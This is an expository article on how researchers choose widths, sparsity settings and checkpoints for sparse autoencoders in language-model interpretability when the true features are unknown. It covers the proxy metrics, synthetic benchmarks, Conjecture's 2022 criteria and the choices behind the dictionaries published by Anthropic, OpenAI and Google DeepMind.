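# Choosing Checkpoints and Settings for Interpretability Tools When the True Features Are Unknown

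## What has to be chosen, and why the right answer is unknown

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside neural networks. Much of the work on language models relies on the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the model's internal state as a short list of active components, ideally ones a person can name. Anyone training an SAE has to choose several numerical settings in advance and then pick one of many trained versions. Nobody knows which components the language model really uses, so there is no correct list to check an SAE against.

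### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model's state for a token is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called activations. Single entries of that vector, called neurons, are poor units of study because one neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

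The usual explanation is superposition: the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here means a property that the network itself represents, such as "this text is in French". According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so that the activation vector x is roughly a weighted sum,

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

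where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is present on the token. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions. A network with ten thousand features must let their directions overlap, and a reading taken along one direction then picks up traces of others.

Training can produce such an arrangement because packing features together loses little information as long as they are rarely present at the same time. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features, each present with probability p, share a single number h = f₁ − f₂. Reading a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second fails only when both are present and cancel out, which happens with probability p². If p is 0.01, that is one token in ten thousand, and the reading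 recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature.

Both ideas remain working assumptions. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) find good support for a weak version of the linear hypothesis, in which some concepts are directions, but also substantial evidence of nonlinear representations. They also note that neurons with mixed responses can arise without superposition. An SAE outputs a list of directions whether or not these assumptions hold.

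### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns the activation vector x into a longer vector z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

E and D are matrices of adjustable weights, b and c are adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of z is one latent, a unit of the tool that may or may not match a feature of the network. Each column of D is the direction that belongs to one latent. The full set of columns is the dictionary, and the number of latents is its width. Training adjusts all the weights to make this loss small:

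loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all the latents' activations multiplied by a coefficient λ. Raising λ leaves fewer latents active, which makes them easier to interpret but loses information and worsens the reconstruction. Practitioners also hold every column of D at length one. Otherwise, training could halve the penalty by halving all the entries of z and doubling all the columns of D, without changing the output or the number of active latents.

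People want to keep the number of active latents small. Gradient descent cannot minimize this number directly because its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so people use an L1 penalty instead. The penalty also reduces the activations of latents that should fire, an effect called shrinkage. Newer designs avoid this in different ways.

TopK drops the sparsity penalty and keeps only the k largest latents on each token. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied it to language models at OpenAI. BatchTopK, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), keeps the n × k largest latents across a batch of n tokens, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one. One dictionary in that paper used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold,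 below which its output is zero. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) trains those thresholds by penalizing the number of active latents directly, using an approximate gradient because that number has no usable gradient of its own.

TopK and BatchTopK let a practitioner set the average number of active latents directly. With L1 and JumpReLU, the practitioner sets the sparsity penalty λ and finds out the number after training, so hitting a target takes a series of trial runs. Bussmann and colleagues used JumpReLU penalties of 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 to get close to 16, 32 and 64 active latents, respectively, on Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google.

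### The choices, and the missing validation set

Once the layer and the sparsity mechanism are fixed, a practitioner still has to choose:

- the width;
- L0, the average number of latents active on one token;
- the seed, which fixes the random starting weights and the order of the data;
- the training text, and how many tokens of it to use;
- the checkpoint, meaning which saved state of the SAE to keep.

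Reasonable researchers choose different settings. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries for *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, on the same layer of the same Gemma model as the BatchTopK study, but almost all of their settings were different.

| Setting, Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | Bussmann and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 16,384 | about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 |
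| Target L0 | 16, 32, 64 | 20, 40, 80, 160, 320, 640 |
| Training text | OpenWebText | The Pile |
| Tokens | 1 billion | 500 million |
| Length of each text passage | 128 tokens | 1,024 tokens |

Three widths and six sparsity levels already make eighteen dictionaries for each architecture, before anyone tries another seed or compares checkpoints.

In supervised learning, choosing among eighteen candidates is routine. To pick a network that spots tumours in scans, an engineer trains eighteen, tests each on a few thousand doctor-labelled scans that were not used in training, and keeps the one that makes the fewest mistakes. The engineer doesn't need to know why one learning rate worked better than another, because the labels are enough to compare the networks.

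SAE training also has held-out data, in practically unlimited supply, and anyone can measure reconstruction error on it. But people want an SAE for its latents, and the loss measures only how well x̂ copies x, a vector they already had. Gao and colleagues contrast this with language models, where the loss measures the quality of the predictions, which are what people want.

A dictionary can have a low reconstruction error and still be useless. Gao and colleagues describe an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly by holding a separate latent for each possible vector, like a lookup table, but it would reveal no structure. At the opposite extreme, Karvonen and colleagues include principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that only rotates the axes, as a baseline. It also reconstructs perfectly, with about as many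 active units as the layer has dimensions. Between these extremes, a wider dictionary gets a lower error partly because it has more latents to choose from, so Gao and colleagues call it unfair to compare errors across widths.

A deeper difficulty, called identifiability, is that even if the activations are sparse sums over some true dictionary, training may settle on a different one. Barez and colleagues explain that when the true directions overlap a good deal, several sparse combinations can produce the same activation vector, and such overlap is probably unavoidable in large language models. They advise researchers to present SAE latents as one valid approximate decomposition among several.

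### The proxy metrics

Instead of measuring agreement with the true features, researchers use proxy metrics, which they can compute without knowing those features. Five such metrics are common.

Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces:

explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (total variance of x)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an SAE that always output the average activation would score 0. Published formulas differ slightly. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the variance of the error in the numerator instead of the mean squared error, so an error that is the same constant vector on every token doesn't lower the score. The decoder offset c normally absorbs such a constant, so the two formulas should then give nearly the same score.

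L0 is a plain count, averaged over tokens:

L0 = mean over tokens of (number of latents with zᵢ > 0)

L0 is paired with explained variance because either number is easy to improve by making the other worse. A lower L0 is not always better, because an SAE with too few active latents can improve its reconstruction by blending correlated features into one latent.

Loss recovered measures whether the language model still works when the reconstruction takes the place of the real activations. Let H be the model's ordinary next-token loss, H₀ its loss when someone overwrites the activations with zeros, and Hᵣ its loss when someone overwrites them with x̂. Then

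loss recovered = (H₀ − Hᵣ) / (H₀ − H)

If the ordinary loss is 3.0, the loss with zeros is 8.0, and the loss with the reconstruction is 3.2, the result is (8.0 − 3.2) / (8.0 − 3.0) = 4.8 / 5.0 = 0.96.

The 0.96 overstates the dictionary's quality, because replacing activations with zeros damages the model so much that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Some researchers replace them with the average activation instead. If that gave a loss of 5.0, the same dictionary would score (5.0 − 3.2) / (5.0 − 3.0) = 0.90, which is why Shi and colleagues insist on reading the two versions separately. Gao and colleagues substituted the reconstructions of a 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4. Loss recovered against zeros was 98.2%, but the language-modelling loss rose to the level expected of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

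The automated interpretability score applies to individual latents. In the version Karvonen and colleagues use, a language model reads passages on which a latent fires and writes a short description of the latent. A language-model judge then reads the description and fourteen new passages in shuffled order, and predicts which passages activate the latent. Ten of the passages are drawn at random, and four are passages on which the latent fires.

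interpretability score = correct predictions / all predictions, averaged over the tested latents

They test 1,000 latents per dictionary, excluding dead latents, which never fire. Even an uninformative judge can score well. If the latent doesn't fire on the random passages, a judge who answered "no" all fourteen times would score 10/14, or 0.71. Descriptions that are too broad can also score well. Gao and colleagues cite a latent that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an explanation covering every use of "stop" earned a high score under an earlier scoring method.

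Sparse probing accuracy is measured on concepts that people have already labelled, such as a text's language or its author's profession. For each concept, Karvonen and colleagues pick the k latents whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples. They then fit a simple classifier to those latents alone, using 4,000 examples for training and 1,000 for testing.

sparse probing accuracy = test examples classified correctly / all test examples

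High accuracy at k = 1 means that a single latent tracks the concept. This test uses labels, but they are labels for human concepts. A dictionary could do badly because the network does not represent the concept in that form. It could also do well on the test's 35 tasks but badly on the thousands of features that nobody has labeled. Gao and colleagues, who built a similar test from 61 datasets, concede that their test rests on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

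### Comparing dictionaries, and data with a known answer

Another way to judge a dictionary is to compare it with a second one. Latent 17 in one training run has no connection with latent 17 in another, so the comparison begins by matching latents across the two dictionaries. The standard measure is the cosine similarity between decoder columns, which is 1 when two columns point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Since all columns have length one, it equals their dot product.

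The matching rule affects the answer more than one might expect. Suppose dictionary A has latents a₁ and a₂ and dictionary B has latents b₁ and b₂, with these similarities.

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| a₂ | 0.90 | 0.20 |

If each latent in A is matched to its nearest neighbour in B, a₁ and a₂ both match b₁ and the average similarity is 0.925. If each latent in B can be used only once, the best pairing is a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁, and the average falls to 0.60. The first rule gives a high average even though A has two near-copies of one latent and nothing resembling b₂. For large dictionaries, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one-to-one pairing. Shi and colleagues caution that recovery percentages from studies with different matching rules do not measure the same rate.

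Agreement between two learned dictionaries shows only that the training procedure gives consistent results, and two runs can make the same mistake. Testing correctness requires comparing a learned dictionary with the true one, so researchers use synthetic data. They choose a set of feature directions, randomly decide which features are present in each sample and how strongly, add up the corresponding directions, and train an SAE on only the sums. They then compare the learned dictionary with the original directions, which are the ground truth.

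The largest standard version is in *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 present in an average sample. Many of the features form hierarchies, as "golden retriever" implies "dog" and "dog" implies "animal", and some tend to occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend an SAE with only 4,096 latents, reasoning that SAEs for real language models also have fewer latents than there are true features.

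Two scores measure success. The average cosine similarity under one-to-one matching measures whether the directions are right. An F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses into one number, measures whether each latent fires when its feature is present. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports the two separately, which shows that a sparse autoencoder can do well on one and poorly on the other, because the decoder sets the directions and the encoder determines when latents fire.

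Chanin and Garriga-Alonso knew the true features, so they could check whether choosing the SAE with the highest explained variance would also select the one that best recovered those features. It would not have. Matryoshka SAEs, in which each nested portion of the dictionary must reconstruct the input on its own, had the best results on both recovery scores despite poor explained variance, though they did worse at low L0. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which select latents one at a time, used the overlap between directions to reconstruct better without learning the true features.

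It is uncertain how far this carries over to a real network. The synthetic features are directions by construction, and it is in doubt whether the features of language models are directions too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore offer the benchmark as a lower bound, because a design that fails under these favourable conditions is unlikely to work elsewhere. Success on the benchmark is much weaker evidence that a design will work on a real network.

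Any choice of dictionary for a real network raises the questions of what the criterion behind it rewards and whether another reasonable choice would have led to a different conclusion about the network. Barez and colleagues describe a narrow dictionary in which one latent fires on "bank" in every sense. In a wider dictionary, that latent may split into one for "investment bank" and one for "river bank". A researcher with only the narrow dictionary might therefore report that the network doesn't distinguish the two meanings, while a researcher using the wider one on the same network might report that it does.

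## The 2022 search for settings without known features

*Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from December 2022, was an early attempt to choose SAE settings without a list of true features. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge wrote it at Conjecture, an AI safety company. They trained SAEs on synthetic data with known features, so they could see which settings recovered them. They looked for signs in the training runs that pointed to the same settings without using the known features, then looked for those signs in a real language model.

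### Synthetic data and a score for recovery

The team drew 512 random feature directions in a 256-dimensional space and made about five features present in an average sample. To decide which features were present, they drew correlated random numbers, one per feature, and converted each into a probability. They multiplied the probabilities by a factor that shrank exponentially down the list of features, so that some features were much more common than others, then rescaled them to keep the average at five. Each feature that was present got a random strength.

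They measured recovery by mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). For each true feature, they found the latent whose decoder column pointed in the most similar direction, and then averaged these best similarities. With G true directions gᵢ and learned directions dⱼ,

MMCS = (1/G) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(gᵢ, dⱼ)

A score of 1 means that every true feature has an exact match. Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. If an SAE blended two perpendicular features into one latent halfway between them, each feature would have a similarity of 0.71 with that latent. A dictionary made entirely of such blends would score about 0.71 without containing any true features.

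At good settings, the SAE recovered the features almost completely. The team had half expected it to reach a low loss without finding them. With exactly 512 latents, MMCS was high for L1 coefficients between about 0.03 and 0.3. Too many latents were active below that range, and too few above it.

Width seemed to matter less. With the coefficient fixed at 0.1, dictionaries between one and eight times the true size recovered nearly all the features, and MMCS fell only slowly as the width grew. This is partly because MMCS ignores any latent that isn't the best match for some feature. An SAE with 4,096 latents has 3,584 more than there are true features, and its MMCS would be the same whether the extra ones were dead, duplicate or meaningless. Conjecture acknowledged that the score doesn't account for redundant copies.

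Larger dictionaries also needed larger coefficients. When the team plotted both settings on logarithmic scales, the good region had a diagonal edge, and they concluded that the two settings had to be searched together. But the diagonal came from their own loss function. They had divided the L1 penalty by the number of latents:

loss = reconstruction error + (λ / width) × ‖z‖₁

Doubling the width therefore halved the penalty on each latent unless λ doubled too. Sharkey later called dividing the penalty by the width "pretty silly". *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*, a replication from June 2023, removed the division. The diagonal lines became vertical, and one coefficient worked across a broad range of widths.

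The mistake also affects the finding about width. In a dictionary eight times the true size, a coefficient of 0.1 puts the same penalty on each latent as 0.0125 does in a dictionary of the true size, and 0.0125 is below the workable range. The experiment therefore unintentionally varied the sparsity penalty on each latent along with the width.

### Three criteria that need no labels

The team couldn't use reconstruction error to choose the penalty coefficient, because SAEs with too weak a penalty reconstructed the data well but recovered the features badly. They proposed three other criteria, hoping that if some property of real data made one unreliable, the others would still work.

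One was the onset of dead latents, or "dead neurons" in the report. A ReLU latent that outputs zero on every input gets no gradient, so training can't revive it. On the synthetic data this almost never happened with 512 latents or fewer, presumably because each latent still had a feature to represent. Latents began to die when either the width or the coefficient was too high. The idea was to raise both and stop just before that point. The largest width and coefficient without dead latents were 512 and 0.177, well inside the range where MMCS was high.

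The team also looked for loss stickiness, a range of values of the coefficient λ over which the losses stayed flat. As λ rose, the reconstruction error held roughly steady and then jumped. The L1 term also had a flat stretch, then dropped to zero when the penalty had turned off every latent. MMCS was high where the two flat stretches overlapped.

This pattern makes sense if the data are sparse sums over one dictionary. That dictionary is both accurate and sparse, so a moderate change in λ should have little effect on what the SAE learns. If the SAE has too few latents, any extra sparsity damages the reconstruction, so there is no flat stretch. Finding the right width from the losses was harder. The team standardized the logarithms of the two losses, added them and looked for peaks in the sum, but they more or less agreed with a reader who called the resulting plot "cursed".

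The last criterion compared dictionaries with each other. The team reasoned that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one. Two SAEs with different random starting weights must resemble each other if both find the true features, whereas two that fail will probably fail differently. The team computed MMCS between each dictionary and every larger one, matching each latent in the smaller dictionary to its nearest neighbour in the larger. They expected the following:

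| Smaller dictionary | Larger dictionary | Expected similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Right size | Right size, different starting weights | Maximum, since both contain the true features |
| Too small | Right size | Lower, since the smaller one blends features or has only the common ones |
| Right size | Too large | About the maximum, since the score ignores the surplus latents |
| Too large | Too large | Fairly high, but the surplus latents don't match each other |

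Similarity should then peak where the smaller dictionary has the right width and the right coefficient, and the team reported that it did.

The prediction for small dictionaries is doubtful, though. A small SAE that blends features will match a larger one poorly, but if a small SAE correctly learns only the most common features, each of its latents will have an excellent match in the larger dictionary. The synthetic results suggest that this happened, because the highest similarity appears at about half the true width. Someone using the criterion without knowing the true number of features could have chosen a dictionary that was missing about half of them.

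### The criteria on a language model

The team had trained the language model, a six-layer transformer with 31 million parameters, on Wikipedia text. They trained SAEs with up to 102,400 latents on the activations of its MLPs, the blocks of ordinary neurons inside each layer. They could not clearly identify the best settings with any of the criteria.

No latents died, even in the largest dictionaries. Taken at face value, this implied more than 100,000 features, or 400 for each of the 256 dimensions of the model's residual stream, the vector that passes from layer to layer. The combined loss dropped sharply at about 1,024 latents and was flat around 32,000, but had no obvious peaks. Similarity between dictionaries never rose above about 0.4. A faint band of higher similarity stretched towards the larger widths, and the team couldn't tell whether it ended within the range they tested.

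The loss plot still showed where the coefficient became too high. Otherwise, the three criteria agreed only in that their results were all compatible with dictionaries that were too small. Conjecture listed small dictionaries as one possible explanation, along with incomplete training and noise in the activations. The synthetic data might also have been too easy, with only two features per dimension. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who consider the usual synthetic experiments too small and unrealistic, use about 21 per dimension in their 2026 benchmark.

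Another explanation on the list, more damaging if true, is that a feature in a real network might be spread over a range of directions instead of having a single one. In that case more than one dictionary can be correct, and two dictionaries might never agree, even with more latents or longer training.

A researcher at Anthropic commented under the report that their team had also seen clear bends in the loss on synthetic data but had not found any on real data.

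Sharkey later regretted publishing the figure of 100,000 features because many readers made too much of it despite the caveats. Another reason to doubt the figure is that the penalty was divided by width. At any given coefficient, the penalty on each latent was 200 times weaker with 102,400 latents than with 512, and a weaker penalty leaves fewer latents dead.

### What the next studies kept

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tried again in early 2023 (*Minor sparse coding update*) with a much smaller language model, whose residual stream had 16 dimensions. They also made the synthetic data harder, with eight features per dimension. This time the plots for the synthetic data and the language model looked much more alike, and the team very tentatively estimated that one layer had between 512 and 1,024 features. They suspected that the SAEs in the first report had been severely undertrained. That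 may be right, but the better match doesn't show it, because they had changed both the model and the synthetic data.

The slides label loss stickiness "deprecated". Sharkey explained that the losses had been combined poorly and that the plots barely distinguished full from partial recovery. The slides also describe a random sample of 31 latents. Many had a clear meaning, such as Greek letters or the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" and "Dr", but Sharkey and colleagues marked six as responding, or possibly responding, to unrelated things.

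The June 2023 replication exposed a problem with averaging the similarities. It measured each latent's similarity separately, using a transformer with a 32-dimensional residual stream, and the values fell into two groups. Some latents had a nearly identical partner in a larger dictionary, while others scored around 0.25 to 0.4, about what random directions would score in that space. The dictionary with 2,048 latents had more latents with a partner than the one with 512, but they made up less than half of the dictionary instead of most of it.

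An average score does not show how many latents recur. Suppose matched latents score 0.95 and unmatched ones 0.30. A dictionary with 400 matched latents out of 512 averages 0.81, and one with 600 out of 2,048 averages 0.49. Choosing by the average would favour the smaller dictionary, although the larger one has 200 more recurring latents.

Researchers then began to use similarity to choose individual latents instead of settings. Riggs (2023), in *Tentatively found 600 monosemantic features in a small LM*, compared two dictionaries trained on Pythia-70M, a small open language model, and treated a close match as a sign that a latent was real. Most unmatched latents were dead, but some were meaningful, and Riggs found more of these after training other dictionaries on more data. A missing match could therefore mean that one SAE had learned a feature that the other had not. Later studies examined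 this possibility by comparing training runs directly.

Selecting for agreement may also tend to discard rare features. *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* (July 2023) reports higher automated interpretability scores for latents that two dictionaries shared. The descriptions of these latents included "instances of the indefinite article 'a'", and the post suggests that dictionaries may agree most on simple, very common features.

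By September 2023, little of the original scheme was left. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, a project that Sharkey supervised, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) varied the L1 coefficient. They found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no "bump" or "knee" to mark a best value. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break activations into sparse parts, but said that confirming it would take many more experiments. If they are right, there is no correct setting for the flat-loss criterion to find, and the premise behind comparing dictionaries is also false.

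Cunningham and colleagues still counted dead latents, but the counts played a smaller role. They counted how many latents fired more than ten times in ten million samples and used these counts to help choose their coefficients, 0.00086 for the residual stream and 0.00032 for the MLPs. With suitable coefficients, residual stream dictionaries could have at least four times as many latents as dimensions before some latents began to die.

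In the MLPs, many latents were dead even with the penalty coefficient at zero, so the penalty could not have been the cause. Cunningham and colleagues attributed the dead latents to the MLP's nonlinearity, which leaves much of the activation space unused, so that latents easily get stuck where they hardly ever fire. In some dictionaries with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half the latents were active enough to score. Taken literally, the dead-latent criterion would imply fewer features than those dictionaries had latents, whereas it had implied more than 100,000 features for the MLP in the 2022 report. The number of dead latents evidently depends on how training goes as well as on how many features there are. Cunningham and colleagues also planned to reinitialize dead latents, which would make a dictionary more useful but remove the signal the criterion relies on.

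Cunningham and colleagues judged their dictionaries mainly by automated interpretability scores and by how precisely they could change the language model's behaviour by editing latents. The interpretability scores didn't show which width to use either, because dictionaries with fewer latents than activation dimensions scored about as well as much larger ones. The main advantage of the larger dictionaries was that they reconstructed more of the activations.

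## How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind chose their published dictionaries

Training SAEs for every part of a language model costs so much that it limits research outside industry, as Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues noted in *Gemma Scope* (2024). Many researchers therefore study dictionaries that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind trained, and their results depend partly on the settings those companies chose.

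### Anthropic's one-layer transformer

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on two one-layer language models that differed only in their seeds. They studied such small models partly because small dictionaries might cover all the models' features. Small dictionaries also take little compute to train, so the team could try many settings quickly. The SAEs broke down the activations of 512 neurons into between 512 and 131,072 latents. The team published 90 dictionaries and concentrated its detailed analysis on one, A/1, which has 4,096 latents.

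The team spent a long time looking for a single number to guide these choices, as test loss does in most of machine learning, but found nothing satisfactory. One idea was to treat an SAE as a way of compressing data and choose the dictionary that needed the least information to describe both the SAE and the activations. But some SAEs with hundreds of active latents per token did better on this measure than much sparser ones, because their reconstruction errors were very low. The measure also didn't generally track how interpretable the latents seemed.

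Bricken and colleagues used four guides: reading latents by hand, reconstruction loss, experiments on synthetic data, and feature density, which is the share of tokens on which a latent fires. Measuring interpretability was too slow for routine tuning, so they often compared runs by feature density, L0, and the language model's loss when it ran on the reconstructions.

Density was useful because the latents often fell into two groups. In one dictionary, one group fired on roughly one token in ten million, and another on roughly one in a hundred thousand. Almost all of the more frequent group were interpretable, but almost none of the rarer group were. Counting the frequent group therefore gave a quick estimate of how many interpretable latents an SAE had. Counting dead latents would have missed the uninterpretable ones, because they did occasionally fire.

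Density is evidence about the latents and not just the loss, but Bricken and colleagues called its link with interpretability anecdotal. They thought the group of rarely active latents was an artifact of SAE training. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work independently, was less sure. More than half of his latents were in this group, and nearly all of those had almost the same encoder direction. The same direction appeared when he changed the random seed, which suggested to him that it reflected something real in the language model, though he couldn't work out what.

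The two groups also don't appear under every training method. Gao and colleagues found only one peak when they plotted the densities of their TopK latents on a logarithmic scale. Their method tries to revive any latent that hasn't fired for ten million tokens, which may be why there was no rare group. Someone using that method would need another way to tell good latents from bad ones.

Some decisions were easy because the same choice improved both the loss and the density plots. Lower learning rates did this when given enough training steps, and so did resampling, in which the team periodically reset dead latents to point towards activations that the SAE was reconstructing badly. More training data made the latents look "sharper" to the people reading them, and the team chose to train on 8 billion activation vectors.

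Width was harder to choose. The team kept finding more latents in wider dictionaries, including rarer ones, and concluded that it hadn't exhausted the model's features. It suggested that the exact number of latents might not be essential, because a dictionary of the wrong size could still show the true features at a coarser or finer resolution. On that view, A/1 could be worth studying even if it had the wrong number of latents.

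The sparsity penalty also made it unclear whether some latents reflected the language model's own representations. The team found hundreds of latents for the word "the" in different contexts, such as "the" in physics and "the" in mathematics. The model may represent each combination separately, or the L1 penalty may have produced these latents, because using one latent for "the in physics" is sparser than using one for "the" and another for "physics". Bricken and colleagues thought the first explanation was at least partly right, because separate representations would let the model make sharper predictions about the next word. Comparing training losses wouldn't show which explanation is right, since the penalty is part of the loss.

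### Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024, Anthropic published three much larger dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained them on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. At this scale they needed a number to optimize, and they used the SAE's training loss.

Templeton and colleagues relied on the loss because, in their experience, dictionaries with a low loss at an L1 coefficient of 5 tended to have interpretable latents, do better on L0 and have fewer dead latents. They had "little confidence" that this was the best measure, and said that another coefficient might have worked better.

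Researchers can't use the loss to choose that coefficient, because changing the coefficient changes how dictionaries rank by loss. Suppose dictionary P has a reconstruction error of 400 and activations that add up to 40, and dictionary Q has an error of 300 and activations that add up to 70.

| L1 coefficient | Loss of P | Loss of Q | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 + 5 × 40 = 600 | 300 + 5 × 70 = 650 | P |
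| 2 | 400 + 2 × 40 = 480 | 300 + 2 × 70 = 440 | Q |

Everything that the team chose by loss therefore depends on the coefficient of 5.

The team used the loss to decide how to divide computing power between dictionary width and training time. The compute needed to train an SAE is roughly proportional to its width times the number of training steps, so the same compute budget can train a wide dictionary for a few steps or a narrow one for many. The team trained SAEs with many combinations of the two and noted which reached the lowest loss for each budget. As the budget grew, the best width and the best number of steps both grew as power laws, with the width growing somewhat faster. The best learning rate fell along another power law.

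Templeton and colleagues extended these trends to larger budgets than they had tested. They used the trends to pick the number of training steps for their largest dictionary, which had 34 million latents. They then tried a narrow range of learning rates and kept the one with the lowest loss.

All three dictionaries averaged fewer than 300 active latents per token and explained at least 65% of the variance. They differed much more in how many of their latents were dead (never fired in ten million tokens).

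| Width | Dead latents | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary is 32 times as wide as the smallest but has only about 11 times as many live latents. Dead latents take as much compute to train as live ones, so the best width for a given amount of compute probably depends on how many latents the training method keeps alive. Templeton and colleagues expected better methods to reduce the number of dead latents. If so, the trends in their experiments may not hold for those methods.

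The team gathered its detailed evidence about features after training. It looked closely at a few latents, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text that activated each latent matched its description. The match was very good when the latents fired strongly. The team had picked these latents because they were easy to interpret, so the test shows that the dictionaries contain some good latents, but not whether a different width or L1 coefficient would have produced more.

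### GPT-4

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, called it "arguably unprincipled" to look for the lowest error for a given budget, because errors aren't comparable across widths. They studied how the error changed anyway, training TopK SAEs with different widths and values of k. For GPT-4, with n latents in the dictionary, they found that

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

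Always guessing the average activation would give an error of 1. The left-hand term shrinks as the dictionary gets wider, and it shrinks faster when k is larger. The right-hand term doesn't depend on width, so that much error would remain even with an enormous dictionary. Gao and colleagues hadn't expected this remaining error. Their best guess was that some of the activations have little structure for an SAE to learn, or are just noise.

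The formula gives these errors for two widths and two values of k:

| Width | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 million | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| About 17 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |

Making the dictionary 16 times wider reduces error less than letting four times as many latents fire, but both changes keep reducing it throughout the range where the formula holds. A practitioner can therefore use the formula to predict an SAE's error, but it gives no obvious best width or number of active latents. The smooth trade-off that Cunningham and colleagues found has no obvious best point either.

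Gao and colleagues therefore used four other measurements, mostly on SAEs for GPT-2 small, an older model whose activations have 768 dimensions. One was the language model's loss when it ran on the reconstructed activations. At a fixed k, both this loss and the reconstruction error fell steadily as the dictionaries got wider.

The other three look at individual latents:

- Probe loss measures how well the best single latent predicts a known label, averaged over the 61 labelled datasets.
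- Explainability measures whether a short pattern of tokens predicts when a latent fires. A program takes text that activates the latent, cuts it down to the shortest piece that still works, and checks which tokens in that piece can be replaced by anything. It then tests the pattern on new text for both false alarms and misses.
- Ablation sparsity measures whether switching off a latent changes the model's predictions for only a few tokens. On average, a latent affected the equivalent of 10–14% of the possible predictions, compared with about 60% for a single entry of the residual stream.

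These measurements mostly agreed with the reconstruction error that wider dictionaries were better. They disagreed about k.

| Measurement | Effect of a wider dictionary | Effect of a larger k |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Better | Better |
| Probe loss | Generally better | Better, then worse |
| Explainability | Generally better | Generally worse |
| Ablation sparsity | Generally better | Better, then worse at k = 512 |

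The results at k = 512 show how reconstruction error can be misleading. When k is close to the number of dimensions, an SAE can reconstruct activations well by finding the directions in which they vary most and keeping those latents active much of the time, similar to principal component analysis. Gao and colleagues found these latents noticeably harder to interpret, but their explainability measurement didn't always reflect this. In a dictionary with 2,048 latents and k = 512, many latents scored well because they fired on so much of the text that a very crude pattern could predict them.

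In GPT-2 small, the best layer also depended on the metric. Early layers had lower reconstruction error, and token patterns explained their latents better, but later layers did better on probe loss and ablation sparsity. The team used layers two-thirds or more of the way through their models, reasoning that these would contain many features without being too specialized for predicting the next token. They had also tried the last layer of GPT-2 small, and the results looked worse.

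OpenAI therefore had evidence from both the loss and the latents for preferring wide dictionaries. The two kinds of evidence did not agree in the same way on k. The team ran out of computing power and stopped training its largest GPT-4 dictionary, which had 16 million latents, before the error had levelled off. Only 7% of those latents were dead, so about 15 million were live, more than in Anthropic's dictionary of 34 million. Gao and colleagues said that many of the latents they found, especially in GPT-4, still responded to too many unrelated things.

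### Gemma Scope

Google DeepMind published many dictionaries and left users to choose among them. In 2024, Lieberum and colleagues released JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of two Gemma 2 models and some layers of a third. The main release contained more than 400 SAEs.

Google DeepMind followed it with SAEs for five Gemma 3 models, with between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. The new collection came out in December 2025 with an online demo, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), on Neuronpedia, a website where people can look through latents. In the technical paper, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, list the same settings for each of the five models:

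| Layers | Widths | Target L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer | 16k, 256k | 10, 100 |
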